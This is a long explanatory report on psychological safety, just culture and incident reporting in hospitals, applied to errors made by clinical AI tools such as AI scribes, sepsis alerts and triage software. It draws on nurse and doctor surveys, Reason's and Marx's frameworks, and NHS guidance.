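The last column needs careful reading because psychological safety was one of the six measures the researchers used to form the groups. The others were tiredness with alerts, moral distress (knowing the right thing to do but feeling unable to do it), mental load, poor sleep and resilience. A group with high strain on most of these measures was likely to have low psychological safety too. The researchers labelled the groups afterwards, when they compared each group's attitudes to AI.

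A separate analysis gives better evidence, finding that nurses with lower psychological safety had a stronger intention to override even with the other factors held constant. Tiredness with alerts mattered most. Average override intention, on a scale from 8 to 40, was 9.4 among the nurses least tired of alerts and 18.9 among the most tired. Moral distress statistically accounted for about a third of that association, and for less of it among nurses who felt safer. All the factors together explained 34% of the variation in override intention.

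Overriding a machine takes some confidence, but Clej and colleagues suggest that in a psychologically unsafe climate, nurses may do it by reflex or covertly. A nurse who silently dismisses a bad alert may protect her patient, but the hospital learns nothing about the tool.

The over-trusting nurses were the least strained and felt the safest, but they were also the most inclined to accept the AI's output. The way the researchers formed the groups could have produced this pattern, and only lower alert fatigue clearly distinguished the over-trusting nurses from the balanced ones. Still, the pattern suggests that a comfortable team will not necessarily question its software.

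Both surveys relied on nurses' self-reports at a single point in time, so they cannot show that psychological safety caused any of the attitudes. A nurse's mood or exhaustion may also have affected all of their answers. Fewer than one in five of the Timișoara nurses had received formal training on any of the AI tools, so some were probably giving their opinion of AI in general. Neither survey measured error reports, overrides or how often the AI was right. It is therefore still unknown whether psychological safety increases the reporting of AI errors.

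### Fear and futility

People also keep quiet because they think speaking up is pointless. According to Edmondson's 1999 paper, people are likely to reveal an error when they believe both that the team will not reject them and that it can do something useful with the information.

A survey of doctors in England asked about fear and futility separately. Wen Wang of the University of Leicester and colleagues surveyed 1,151 early-career doctors in 25 NHS trusts between May and July 2023, and the British Sociological Association publicised the results in September 2026. About 20% agreed that they had kept silent about unsafe clinical practices in the previous year because they feared conflict, and about 22% agreed that they had because raising concerns seemed futile. When asked instead about unprofessional behaviour, 26% said they had kept silent for fear of damaging their careers.

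The survey was not about AI, and the percentages for fear and futility may overlap, since a doctor can feel both. The percentages are also shares of all respondents, so if some saw nothing unsafe that year, silence was more common among those who did than the percentages show. But futility was at least as common a reason as fear of conflict, and the two need different remedies. A consultant's thanks for speaking up does little for a junior doctor who expects the software company to ignore her, while a doctor who dreads the consultant may stay silent even if the hospital fixes faults promptly.

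Futility may be an even bigger obstacle with AI, because a ward team can't change the model inside an AI scribe the way it can change how it hands over patients. Its members have to believe that someone elsewhere in the hospital, and probably at the vendor, will act. They learn whether to believe this partly from what they hear back after a report. In the furniture company, Edmondson found that a team's confidence in its own abilities had no association with learning behaviour once she took psychological safety into account. This might suggest that fear is what matters, but a factory team can often fix the problems its members bring up, so the finding may not apply to ward teams using AI.

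Wang also links silence to how hospitals treat their doctors more generally. Doctors who had been bullied, harassed or discriminated against were 25% more likely to keep silent about unsafe practice, while those who thought their employer dealt effectively with bullying were 13% less likely to. Doctors who were burned out or worried about finding a job were also more likely to keep silent. These are associations from one survey, but they suggest that a hospital can't make staff feel safe reporting AI errors if they are still afraid of other things at work.

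### When AI monitors the staff

Some hospital AI systems produce data about staff. A system that logs when a nurse answers an alert or completes a chart can show whether she was late. If she reports a near miss, she gives her manager a reason to look at those logs. She may decide it is safer to say nothing, even if her colleagues would support her.

Black Book Research, a market-research firm, surveyed 202 nurses in August 2026. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports that 65% felt watched or tracked by at least one AI system, and 51% said that managers used data from AI in performance reviews or coaching. Only 38% felt safe overriding AI, and 33% said they were less willing to report a near miss.

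Other answers suggest how this might happen. Of the nurses, 56% said that managers treat AI output as objective even when it lacks context, and 57% had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions. A nurse who overrides an alert may therefore have to justify her decision to a manager who treats the alert as objective. About half had changed the timing of their documentation or the order of care to avoid negative flags, and 49% used workarounds to reduce alerts. If nurses adjust their records to avoid flags, the hospital also loses some of the evidence it needs to investigate errors in the monitoring system.

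The survey is small, and TechTarget does not say how Black Book found its respondents. Nurses who dislike AI may have been more likely to respond. The published figures also do not show whether the nurses who felt watched were the same ones who had become less willing to report, or what the 33% were comparing their current willingness to. The result gives hospitals a reason to ask their own nurses, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many reports monitoring suppresses.

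In November 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, published *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), which draws on focus groups with nurses. The report opens with a night shift worked by "Susan", a fictional nurse based on the experiences of real ones. She encounters at least eight kinds of AI before morning. She spends part of the night looking for errors in AI-written chart summaries and suggesting corrections, and all week she has failed to find anyone with the power to override the scheduling system. Wells and Park write that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

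Susan's difficulty with the schedule is closer to futility than fear, since nobody has threatened her but she has no one to tell. She is a composite character, so her story can't show how common this is, and the institute has a clear point of view. But her week shows how a nurse could be willing to report an AI error and still be unable to.

Hospitals have legitimate reasons to monitor staff. Erlanger bought its drug-tracking software to detect theft, and the theft there put patients at risk. A hospital can keep such a system and still promise that a report about an AI tool will not prompt a search of the reporter's own activity data, but nurses will believe that promise only if managers keep it.

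### What leaders and teams have tried

Advice on how to raise psychological safety is plentiful, but little of it has been tested. Augusto, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Nurse Managers in Promoting Psychological Safety and Patient Safety*, reviewed 25 publications on nurse managers. Recurring behaviours included being visible on the ward, listening, giving constructive feedback and supporting staff who speak up. Most of the quantitative studies were surveys at one point in time, so they can't rule out that nurses who already feel safe give their managers better ratings. The reviewers also did not assess the quality of the included studies.

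According to Kingston and colleagues, intensive care staff felt safer when the team leader encouraged input, gave reasons for important decisions and admitted uncertainty. They felt less safe on days when the workload seemed to hurt their performance. That too is an association, but it suggests that a manager's good habits may not make up for a badly staffed shift.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Inclusive Leadership, Psychological Safety, AI Readiness, and Nurses' AI Literacy*, surveyed 1,334 nurses in ten Chinese hospitals three times between September 2025 and March 2026. Nurses who saw their leaders as open and available tended to report more psychological safety three months later, and those who felt safer tended to rate their own understanding of AI more highly three months after that. Surveying the nurses over time provides stronger evidence than a single survey would. However,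 nurses who rate their AI skills highly are not necessarily better at finding errors, and the study did not measure error reports.

In a more direct test, heart and chest surgery teams received teamwork training, and researchers surveyed 73 clinicians at the start and 68 after six months and again after a year. According to Montgomery and colleagues, psychological safety scores across the group did not change significantly, but daily ratings of teamwork and of comfort in speaking up improved. Errors tended to fall, but error reporting did not rise significantly. The researchers suspected that staff were now settling minor errors among themselves and no longer saw the point of reporting them.

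That could be a good outcome for a slip in the operating room, because the people who talk about it are the ones who can avoid repeating it. But if a doctor and nurse discuss an AI scribe's omissions only with each other, they don't help the other wards that use it. A hospital that trains teams to speak up about AI has to ask them explicitly to tell someone outside the team as well.

Montgomery and colleagues cite a 2021 review of broader programmes to get health workers to speak up and conclude that they have not succeeded so far. Part of the reason may be that the programmes rely on what people say they would do. A nurse who says in a questionnaire that she would challenge a doctor might not do so in person.

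Several other ideas are still mostly proposals. Kingston and colleagues describe suggestions that one research group developed from interviews with hospital teams, such as setting aside meeting time for non-operational matters and asking junior members for their views. As of 2022, nobody had shown that these suggestions raised psychological safety, and Kingston and colleagues wrote that guidance on which interventions work was incomplete.

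In teaching slides, Edmondson (2023) advises leaders to say openly that things will go wrong and that anyone who speaks up could prevent a failure. Her example is an airline captain who tells his crew that he has never flown a perfect flight and adds, "I need to hear from you." A ward manager could do the same with a new AI scribe by telling staff at handover that it will leave things out and that she wants to know when it does. This takes almost no effort, gives staff a reason to look for omissions, and makes a report about the scribe sound less like an accusation against the doctor who signed the note.

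Hospitals have also tried rewards and public promises. The Becker's Hospital Review article *'Hard on processes, not people'* describes monthly "good catch awards" at the University of Kansas Health System for staff who raise an important concern about a patient. Ascension, a large US hospital group, promises in its We've Got Your Back campaign that people who raise a concern in good faith will not face embarrassment. The article gives no figures on whether either program changed how much staff report.

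None of these measures has been shown to increase reports of AI errors, so a hospital that tries one should test whether it works. It could introduce the measure on some wards before others, compare their reports per thousand AI outputs, and check a sample of outputs on all the wards for errors. If reports rise on the early wards and the true error rate stays the same, the measure probably worked.

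### Whether a team can feel too safe

Becker's describes research suggesting that too much psychological safety can lead people to take unnecessary risks, or teams to stop holding their members responsible. Hoda Asmar, chief clinical officer of the health system Providence, told Becker's that she had seen no such effects there. "Psychological safety is not about shirking tough feedback or avoiding challenging conversations," she said.

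Edmondson made a similar point in 1999 when she distinguished psychological safety from permissiveness. Her distinction answers critics who misunderstood the term, but there is also evidence that too much psychological safety can do harm. Montgomery and colleagues cite a study by Eldor and colleagues in which very high levels could harm nurses' performance on routine tasks, perhaps because the nurses became distracted or experimented. Reading the fortieth AI draft of the day is also a routine task. A doctor who is confident that nobody will blame her for a missed error may read it less carefully, although no study has tested this with AI drafts.

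Kingston and colleagues summarise more practical concerns from interviews with 30 intensive care staff. A doctor making an urgent decision can have trouble concentrating when everyone offers an opinion, and a team that hears several plans may lose track of which one it is following. Some people may also use the freedom to speak up to criticise colleagues they dislike. With AI, a doctor in the middle of a resuscitation needs to hear at once that the software has the wrong drug dose, but staff can wait until afterwards to report that it misspelled the patient's street.

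None of this justifies keeping staff afraid. Fear might make a doctor read more carefully, but it would also make her hide the errors she finds too late, and the hospital needs to know about those to fix the tool. The hospital can require doctors to read every draft before signing and still welcome reports from those who miss an error. Before a doctor can rely on that, she needs to know how the hospital will judge her for signing a note with an error in it.

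## Just culture: how a hospital judges staff after an AI error

Under just culture, a hospital judges staff by the choices they made and the conditions they worked in, regardless of the harm that followed. If a hospital punishes a doctor for signing a faulty note, her colleagues have a reason to keep quiet about theirs, but a promise never to punish anyone would also protect a surgeon who operates drunk.

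In an influential account of just culture, the psychologist James Reason (1997, *Engineering a Safety Culture*) argued that staff would not take a blanket amnesty seriously and would think it unjust. He also thought that truly reckless or malicious acts were rare, and that an organisation needs agreed principles for telling them apart from other acts.

### Reason's questions and Marx's categories

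Reason set out questions for a manager to ask about each unsafe act separately. The manager asks whether the person intended both the act and its consequences, in which case it may be sabotage. If not, the manager asks whether the person had taken drugs or alcohol, and whether they knowingly broke a safe operating procedure. If they knowingly broke one, the manager asks whether it was available, workable, intelligible and correct. Reason treats breaking a good procedure as possibly reckless, but calls breaking an unworkable one a "system-induced violation" because the organisation caused it.

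If she did not knowingly break a procedure, the manager applies the substitution test, which Reason took from Neil Johnston. The manager imagines a colleague with comparable qualifications and experience in her place, seeing events as they unfolded, and asks whether that colleague would have acted differently. If the answer is "probably not", blame is inappropriate. Reason suggests also asking her peers whether they could be sure of not making the same mistake. Even if the colleague would have acted differently, blame may still be inappropriate, since poor training or inexperience may explain the error.

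David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, helped to bring just culture into American hospitals. His *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001) describes a Texas hospital that gave nurses penalty points for medication errors. The outcome added 5 points if the error did no harm and 70 if it killed the patient. A nurse with more than 55 points could be fired. A well-meaning nurse whose patient died could therefore lose her job, while a drunk nurse whose error did no harm might get only coaching or a written warning.

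Marx wanted hospitals to judge the risk that a person chose to take. He later sorted behaviour into three classes, which ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior* matches with responses:

| Behaviour | What the person did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Made a slip or mistake without meaning to | Console her and redesign the system |
| At-risk behaviour | Took a shortcut without seeing the risk, or in the mistaken belief that it was small or justified | Coach her and remove the reasons for the shortcut |
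| Reckless behaviour | Consciously disregarded a risk she knew to be substantial and unjustifiable | Consider remedial or disciplinary action |

In Marx's scheme, behaviour is reckless rather than at-risk only if the person knew the risk; knowing the rule is not enough. Reason's questions are stricter. Suppose a doctor knows she must read every AI draft but skims them because the last forty were fine. Under Reason's scheme she may be reckless, because she knowingly broke a workable rule. Under Marx's, her behaviour is probably at-risk, because she no longer sees the danger in skimming. Marx's category fits better, since people come to believe skimming is safe after a run of good drafts.

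### The questions the NHS asks

Managers in England now use NHS England's *Being fair tool* (2025), a two-page decision guide. It replaced the just culture guide of 2018, according to Academy for Healthcare Science's *NHS England launch "Being Fair" tool for fair responses to safety incidents*. Managers may use it only after a review of the wider system has begun and has raised a concern about someone's conduct or fitness to practise. A member of the patient safety team and a member of the workforce team must work through it together, in this order:

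1. **Substitution.** Would peers with comparable experience and qualifications have acted the same way in similar circumstances? If not, or if nobody is sure, did the person get the training her peers got, have managers considered her background, and was her supervision up to standard?
2. **Foresight.** Did an agreed protocol or accepted practice cover what she did, and was it workable?
3. **Deliberate harm.** Is there any suggestion of recklessness, wilful neglect or intent to harm?
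4. **Health.** Is there any sign of substance use or illness?
5. **Mitigating circumstances.** Does anything else significant help to explain what she did?

Managers normally stop assessing her and go back to examining the system if her peers would have done the same, if they find a gap in her training or supervision, or if the protocol was missing or unworkable. They continue only if they still suspect recklessness, wilful neglect or malice. If they find no mitigating circumstances by the end, she may face more training, supervision or discipline.

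The 2018 guide began by asking about deliberate harm, as a copy from EPUT, an NHS trust in Essex, shows. If a doctor overlooked a line in an AI draft, managers would have had to ask whether the doctor meant to hurt the patient before asking whether anyone else would have spotted the line. The new order puts the more likely explanation first.

NHS England does not mention AI in the tool, but its questions apply easily to AI. *Promote a culture of openness and learning*, guidance from the NMC, the UK's nursing regulator, already includes product design and working practices among the things to consider. The four cases below are hypothetical.

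### A signed note with a missing symptom

A doctor finishes a crowded clinic and signs twenty AI-drafted notes. One leaves out a patient's weight loss, and nobody follows it up for months.

The hospital should first ask how often this AI scribe omits things, whether a recent update made it worse, and whether the doctor could easily compare the draft with a transcript. It should also ask whether anyone had taught her to look for omissions and how much time she had. If a careful check takes two minutes, 20 notes take 40 minutes, and the clinic's schedule may have left no time for checking.

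The next step is the substitution test, in which managers consider what a comparable colleague would have done. They usually have to imagine this, but with an AI draft they can find out by giving the same draft, mixed in with others, to comparable doctors at the end of an equally busy clinic. Biro's simulation came close to this, and at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each planted error. If most of the doctor's colleagues would also miss the omission, the fault lies in the design of the check. The hospital should then console her and change the check, perhaps by asking the nurse who heard the conversation to read the note as well.

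The result is harder to interpret when most colleagues would have caught the error. Suppose every doctor has a 30% chance of missing a certain kind of omission each time it occurs. After ten such omissions, 97% of doctors will have missed at least one (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If the hospital treated a single miss as failing the test, it would be blaming whoever's miss came to light. Before deciding that a doctor is unusual, it would need to compare her record over many drafts with her colleagues' records. Staff may reasonably fear that kind of monitoring, so the hospital should keep it for cases where a review has already raised a concern.

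A small panel can also mislead. If half of all doctors would miss the omission, a panel of ten still has a 17% chance of including three or fewer who would.

The test could allow standards to slide, because if all the doctors come to trust the scribe too much, none of them is to blame for doing so. Punishing one of them would do little to prevent this. Marx points out that punishment deters people who choose to take a risk but has little or no effect on people who do not mean to make a mistake. The hospital still has to deal with the over-trust by changing the scribe, the schedule and the training.

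The judgement changes if the doctor signed all twenty notes without opening them. If her colleagues do the same, this is at-risk behaviour, and the hospital should coach the whole group. If she is the only one who does it, and she continues after learning that it has harmed a patient, she may be reckless.

### A correct alert that a nurse dismissed

At 2:14 a.m., a sepsis model flags a patient. A nurse dismisses the alert a minute later, and by morning the patient is in intensive care with sepsis. Anyone reading the log can see that the software was right and the nurse was wrong.

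Hindsight bias is the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were. Outcome bias, which Marx and ECRI call severity bias, is the tendency to judge people more harshly when the result is worse. An AI log makes both biases more likely. It shows reviewers a clear, timed warning that they already know mattered, but the nurse did not know that at 2:15, and the log leaves out most of what else she was dealing with.

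The way the hospital chooses cases to investigate makes this worse. Suppose 88% of the model's alerts are false, as in the evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model. Of every 100 alerts, 12 concern patients who have sepsis. If the hospital investigates only when a patient becomes seriously ill, it will find that the nurse was wrong every time, because it will review only dismissals from among those 12 and never the other 88, where dismissing the alert was right.

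A 12% chance of sepsis is still a good reason to check the patient, but if each check takes ten minutes, 100 alerts need almost 17 hours of nursing time. The hospital should therefore find out how many alerts the nurse had that night, how many patients she was looking after, and how often the model was wrong on her ward. It should also find out whether the alert included a reason or only a score, and what she had been trained to do with it.

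The hospital should wait until then to ask what she did. If she examined the patient, found nothing worrying and dismissed the alert, she used the judgement the hospital wanted. If she dismissed it without examining the patient, as her colleagues usually do, the ward has an at-risk habit. If a workable protocol required a bedside check and only she ignored it, managers have reason to move on to the later questions.

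To reduce hindsight bias, the hospital could give reviewers the record up to 2:15 with the outcome removed, along with similar records of several dismissals that turned out to be right. The reviewers could judge them all without knowing which was which. They should also consider the opposite case, where a nurse follows an alert that turns out to be wrong. A hospital that blames staff both for overriding the AI when it is right and for following it when it is wrong expects them to know the outcome in advance.

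Reviewers may also judge a nurse differently from a doctor. In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), Marx says that hospital staff held "radically different views" of accountability depending on whether a doctor or a nurse had failed to clean their hands. Staff also tended to expect no action against a doctor whose lapse caused no harm. Marx argues that reckless behaviour calls for the same response whether or not it causes harm. By the same reasoning, the hospital should respond to the nurse who dismissed the alert as it would have if the patient had been well in the morning.

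### A check that nobody has time for

An emergency department requires a second nurse to confirm every urgency level that its triage software suggests. On busy evenings nobody does this. One evening the software ranks a man with a heart attack as non-urgent, and he waits for three hours.

The substitution test is easy to apply here because the whole team skips the check. It is more useful to question the people who designed the check. Did they work out how many nurses it would take? Had staff told a manager that it was impossible on a busy evening? Had anyone shown the team which kinds of patient the software tends to get wrong, or had the software's good record made the check seem pointless? If there were too few nurses to do the check, skipping it was what Reason calls a system-induced violation.

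Disciplining the team would also deprive the hospital of information. Marx cites a US airline that found a knowing breach of company policy in over half of its maintenance mishaps. Most came from habits that had developed without the workers realising how much risk they added. Marx warns that if an employer punishes every deliberate breach, staff will say they followed the procedure. The hospital would then believe that two nurses had checked the heart-attack patient and missed him, and it might retrain them in a check they had not done.

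Excusing the team still leaves the next patient facing the same risk. ECRI recommends that managers who see a shortcut coach staff before it leads to harm, and remove whatever makes the safe choice difficult. Repeating the policy is not coaching, since the nurses already know it. The hospital could provide a second nurse, require the check only for patients the software ranks as non-urgent, or stop using the software when the department is too short-staffed to check it. If managers knew about the skipped checks and did nothing, the hospital should judge them by the same questions, including whether they had the money or authority to act.

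### Patient data in an unapproved chatbot

A doctor pastes a medical history, including the patient's name and date of birth, into a public chatbot to draft a referral letter. A colleague sees this and reports it.

The *Being fair tool* covers only patient safety incidents, so it does not apply if the patient's care was unaffected. The NHS has a separate document for data incidents, *A just culture guide for information governance and cyber security*, with much the same principles. In its case study, "Dr H" was so busy in a new post that she missed her induction and saw patients on her first day. Months later she typed her password into a fraudulent email form. She then saw a warning about the email but told nobody, because her systems still worked. The trust decided that she should have reported the incident, but that the trust shared the responsibility. It changed its policy so that staff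 have time for security training before they start work.

Fear of blame can stop an organisation, as well as its staff, from reporting. This was the trust's fourth such incident that year, and it had worried that telling national bodies would bring regulatory action.

In the chatbot case, the hospital should first ask whether it offered an approved tool that could draft the letter, whether it had told staff which tools they could use and why, and whether the doctor was writing letters late at night because her clinics left no time for them. Then it can ask what she understood. If she believed that the chatbot stored nothing, and half the department uses it the same way, this is at-risk behaviour, and the hospital should coach the department and provide a safe alternative. If she knew the danger to the patient's privacy, had already been warned, and did it again to save time, her behaviour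 is much closer to recklessness.

Suppose the chatbot also put the wrong drug dose in the letter and the doctor missed it. Managers should judge the missed error separately from the privacy breach. Reason considers an error more blameworthy if the person was knowingly breaking a safety procedure at the time, because doing so makes errors more likely. That argument is weaker here if an approved tool would probably have made the same mistake, since breaking the privacy rule then did little to cause the wrong dose.

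### Who draws the line

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher at Griffith University in Australia, objects that schemes like these leave open who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. *Restorative Just Culture* (Kaur, de Boer and colleagues, 2019), which Dekker co-wrote, links the answer to power, arguing that a person's rank partly determines whether a punishment seems just. It also argues that questions about culpability discourage staff from giving bad news and change how they give it.

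The objection is stronger with AI. The hospital that chose the scribe, set the clinic's schedule and told doctors to check every draft also decides whether a doctor checked carefully enough. It has an interest in finding that she did not, because if she did, the hospital may be at fault for buying a poor product or giving her too little time.

Marx argues that each organisation has to teach its staff about the risks, and that its local culture, rather than an outside expert, then determines what is reckless. A hospital can declare a shortcut reckless, but staff will go back to it unless the hospital enforces the rule consistently. This makes judgements more predictable, but it does not settle whose view prevails when managers and nurses disagree. NHS England requires two teams and a prior review of the system, which gives some protection, but both teams still work for the hospital.

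With AI, a hospital can decide much of what separates acceptable from blameworthy conduct before anyone makes a mistake. When it introduces an AI scribe, it can agree with the doctors what they must check and how much time they will have. It can also promise that any later judgement will involve a clinician who does the same job and had no part in buying the tool. The hospital would still hold most of the power, but it would find it harder to invent a standard after an error.

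Dekker's alternative is restorative just culture, which starts by asking who is hurt, what they need, and who is obliged to meet those needs. In the scribe case, the patient may need an apology and prompt tests, the doctor may need support, and someone has to get the scribe fixed. NHS England now puts Dekker's three questions at the start of the *Being fair tool*, so the two approaches are less opposed than they once were. Restorative practice does not remove the line, as its best-known NHS trial shows.

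### Evidence from just-culture programmes

Mersey Care, an NHS trust in the Liverpool area with about 8,000 staff, introduced restorative practice in 2016. Over 18 months it replaced investigations of supposed offenders with conversations among everyone involved, removed judgemental language from its policies, and trained staff as just-culture ambassadors. It also stopped suspending people unless there was evidence of a threat, although someone still had to judge whether there was one.

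Kaur and colleagues compared the trust's records from before and after the programme. Disciplinary and suspension cases in two operational units fell from 66 to 37. Reports of adverse events rose by between 7% and 18% a year from 2014 to 2017, and requests for face-to-face counselling rose from an average of 283 a year to 378. They estimated the economic benefit at about £2.5 million, assuming that the programme accounted for half of the savings they found.

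The fall in cases shows only that the trust carried out its policy of suspending fewer people. The rise in reports is more interesting, but the period measured begins two years before the programme did. Kaur and colleagues also had no comparison trust and had to assume that the true number of incidents stayed about the same. Two of the authors worked for Mersey Care, and most of the interviewees were managers or executives.

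Later figures are larger but no easier to interpret. In a case study published by NHS England (2019), the trust reported that disciplinary investigations fell by 54% over two years, while its workforce more than doubled. Northumbria University (2020), which runs courses on the method with Mersey Care, reported that investigations fell by 85% and suspensions by 95%. None of these figures shows whether patients became safer.

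Reason gives an older example from British Airways, which told its flight crews that it would not normally discipline anyone over a safety incident they reported, unless they had taken a risk that no reasonably prudent employee would have taken. Reports more than trebled between 1990 and 1995, and the number in the most serious risk categories fell by two thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. The promise may explain only part of these changes, because the airline was also giving crews regular feedback and had introduced a confidential questionnaire.

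*Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 quantitative hospital studies published since 2021. Staff who worked in just and supportive cultures generally suffered less distress after an incident, which is a good reason to treat them fairly. But most of the studies were surveys at a single point in time, and none followed staff to see whether such a culture led them to report more incidents or speak up more.

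Safety organisations nevertheless recommend just culture for AI. Healthcare Innovation's *AI for Diagnostics Tops ECRI's Patient Safety Challenge List* (2026) reports that ECRI advised hospitals to foster a just culture, encourage staff to speak up about problems with AI, and investigate their concerns. The advice is a good guide to current practice, but it is not evidence that a just culture leads staff to report more AI errors.

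## What incident reporting in other medical settings shows

Studies of incident reporting outside AI show that hospitals miss a large share of the harm in their care, even where the law requires a reporting system. The reasons are less clear. Some studies point to fear, while others suggest that staff are mostly short of time or unsure what to report.

### How much harm hospitals miss

For *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) had reviewers read the records of 770 randomly chosen patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, who left hospital in October 2018. The reviewers found 299 events in which care had harmed a patient. In 2023 the office asked the hospitals whether they had captured each event, and it got answers about 266.

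HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) reports that hospitals had no record of 49% of the patient harm events in their incident reporting or other surveillance systems. For another 16%, it was unclear whether hospitals had captured the event, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Hospitals definitely captured the remaining 94 events, or 35%.

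Even the 35% figure overstates how much staff reported. Hospitals found these 94 events most often by reviewing records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%), and staff reports seem to have come third. If staff reported no more than 40% of them, they reported at most 38 of the 266 events, or about 14%.

That matches the figure for ten years earlier. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) estimated that incident reports captured 14% of harm events among patients discharged in October 2008. The share of events missed later fell from 86% to 49%, but the earlier study counted only incident reporting systems, while the later one included other kinds of surveillance. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* and the deputy inspector general, Maxwell (2025), in *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm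 Events to CMS and States*, both treat the fall as an improvement, though hospitals may have become better at searching for harm without their staff reporting any more of it.

TechTarget lists the reasons hospitals gave for missing events. In 46% of cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm, often because it was a known complication or side effect. In 20%, they could not tell it apart from the patient's underlying disease. In about one in six, capturing such events was not standard practice. In only 8% of cases, hospitals said their systems should have caught the event. Fear is not on the list, but a hospital answering a federal survey about an event five years earlier would rarely know that a nurse had kept quiet out of fear.

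The 20% is worrying for AI errors. If an AI scribe leaves out a patient's weight loss and doctors find her cancer six months late, it will look as though the cancer simply grew, and nobody will have an obvious reason to go back to the note.

Hospitals can fail to report events even when the law requires it if staff misjudge what the requirement covers. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to outside bodies, but Maxwell found that they had reported only five. One hospital did not report a bowel infection because staff thought the patient had arrived with it, although it had developed more than three days after admission. The inspector general recommended that federal agencies agree on common definitions of harm. The agencies accepted the recommendation, but HHS OIG still lists it as unimplemented.

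### Fear, time and not knowing what to report

Archer, Hull and colleagues reviewed 110 articles covering more than 29,000 participants in *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* (2017). They counted 748 mentions of things that discouraged reporting. The most common was fear of adverse consequences (161 mentions), followed by the reporting process (110) and features of the incident, such as how much harm it did (92).

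The order of these barriers depends partly on how Archer and colleagues sorted the mentions. They put the time a report takes (29 mentions) under process, but heavy workload and competing priorities (50) under work environment. Together, these are 79 mentions of being too busy. Another 67 concerned confusion about how to report or what counts as an incident. Fear was still mentioned far more often, but it is a broad category that covers lawsuits, blame, lost jobs and what colleagues might think.

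A national survey in Japan gives a very different picture. Kurihara, Watari and colleagues (2022), in *Nationwide survey on Japanese residents' experience with and barriers to incident reporting*, analysed answers from 5,810 doctors in their first two years after medical school. Of the 4,449 who had encountered a safety incident in the past year, 1,842 (41%) had filed no report. The survey offered eight possible barriers:

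| Barrier | All | Filed a report in the past year | Filed none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting takes time | 45.1% | 51.9% | 39.1% |
| I don't know the criteria | 32.5% | 24.8% | 39.3% |
| I don't know the procedure | 18.0% | 5.6% | 28.9% |
| Reporting is a mental burden | 13.4% | 11.7% | 14.9% |
| I get no feedback | 9.8% | 12.6% | 7.4% |
| Senior doctors tend not to report | 8.8% | 7.4% | 9.9% |
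| Nothing will improve | 6.6% | 8.3% | 5.2% |
| I will be punished | 6.3% | 5.5% | 6.9% |

The two studies disagree partly because they count different things. Archer and colleagues counted mentions in research articles, and a single article could add several. They acknowledge that their counts may reflect what researchers have studied most, so fear could appear often because researchers asked about it. Kurihara and colleagues counted people, which is a better guide to how common a barrier is, but only among very junior doctors in one country.

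The Japanese survey may also understate fear. "I will be punished" is much narrower than Archer's category, which includes embarrassment and damaged relationships. Even counting everyone who called reporting a mental burden, the share is at most 20%, less than half the share who mentioned time. The setting may also have discouraged frank answers, because the doctors filled in the questionnaire after a national training exam and their own programme directors collected the forms. The directors returned the forms in a secured envelope, but a doctor who expected punishment for reporting an incident might still have hesitated to say so on the form.

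Fear could also matter more than its share of answers suggests, because it may keep doctors from reporting their own worst mistakes, whereas a lack of time probably leads them to skip minor incidents first. Neither study measured which kinds of incidents went unreported for each reason.

The last two columns of the table show that doctors who had not reported often didn't know what to report or how. Those who had reported were more likely to complain about the time it took, the lack of feedback and the lack of improvement. The table compares different people at a single point in time, but the pattern suggests that a hospital that teaches staff to use its reporting system should expect complaints about it to follow.

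Time is likely to be an even bigger obstacle for AI errors. Suppose a doctor needs 20 seconds to put a missing symptom back into a draft and ten minutes to fill in an incident form. Reporting the error then takes 30 times as long as fixing it, and she may have to fix several a day.

### NHS exception reporting before and after February 2026

England recently redesigned NHS exception reporting to address both fear of reporting and paperwork. The scheme covers doctors' hours and training, not clinical errors, so it cannot show what would lead a doctor to admit that she missed a wrong dose. It is still a useful comparison because the people reporting are junior and their reports can annoy the seniors who supervise them.

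Under the old rules, a consultant or another senior doctor had to sign off each report. *Making exception reporting work* (Ireland, 2025) describes a survey of 3,000 resident doctors by the BMA, the doctors' union, which found that 94% worked extra hours every month and 52% never reported them. Some had never received a login. Others who stayed half an hour late could then have to spend half an hour in a meeting about it. Many depended on the same consultants for references, and Keith Farrell-Dillon of the BMA said the worry was "what if the wrong consultant hears about it". The union was negotiating over the scheme and had an interest in publicising its faults, but a consultant who also represents the union's members told Ireland that she saw surprisingly few reports.

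Because so many doctors did not report, the counts were hard to interpret. In the first national analysis, the health-service trade journal HSJ found about 60,000 reported breaches of contract. One London trust had 2,569 reports from 440 junior doctors, almost six each, while a trust in Sheffield had 1,935 from more than 590, about three each. The London doctors may have been more overworked, or just more willing to report it.

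The rules changed on 4 February 2026:

- Reports of extra hours now go to the human resources department, and reports of missed training go to the director of medical education. According to NHS Employers' *Exception reporting* (2025), the guardian of safe working hours oversees them all, including any that a doctor later withdraws.
- If a doctor worked up to two extra hours, the employer can ask only whether she worked them. NHS Employers' *Exception reporting reform background information* (2026) rules out judging in hindsight whether she should have stayed. Longer periods can lead to an investigation to make sure staffing is safe.
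- Supervisors cannot see data that identify the doctor without her consent, with limited exceptions. A proven breach brings a £500 fine.
- Employers must give new starters access within seven days. If a doctor cannot open or complete a report and the employer fails to fix this within another seven days, it pays a fine every week until it does. BMA's *Exception reporting in England* (2026) puts this fine at £250 at first and £500 from August 2026.
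- Nobody may discourage doctors from reporting or make them suffer for it.

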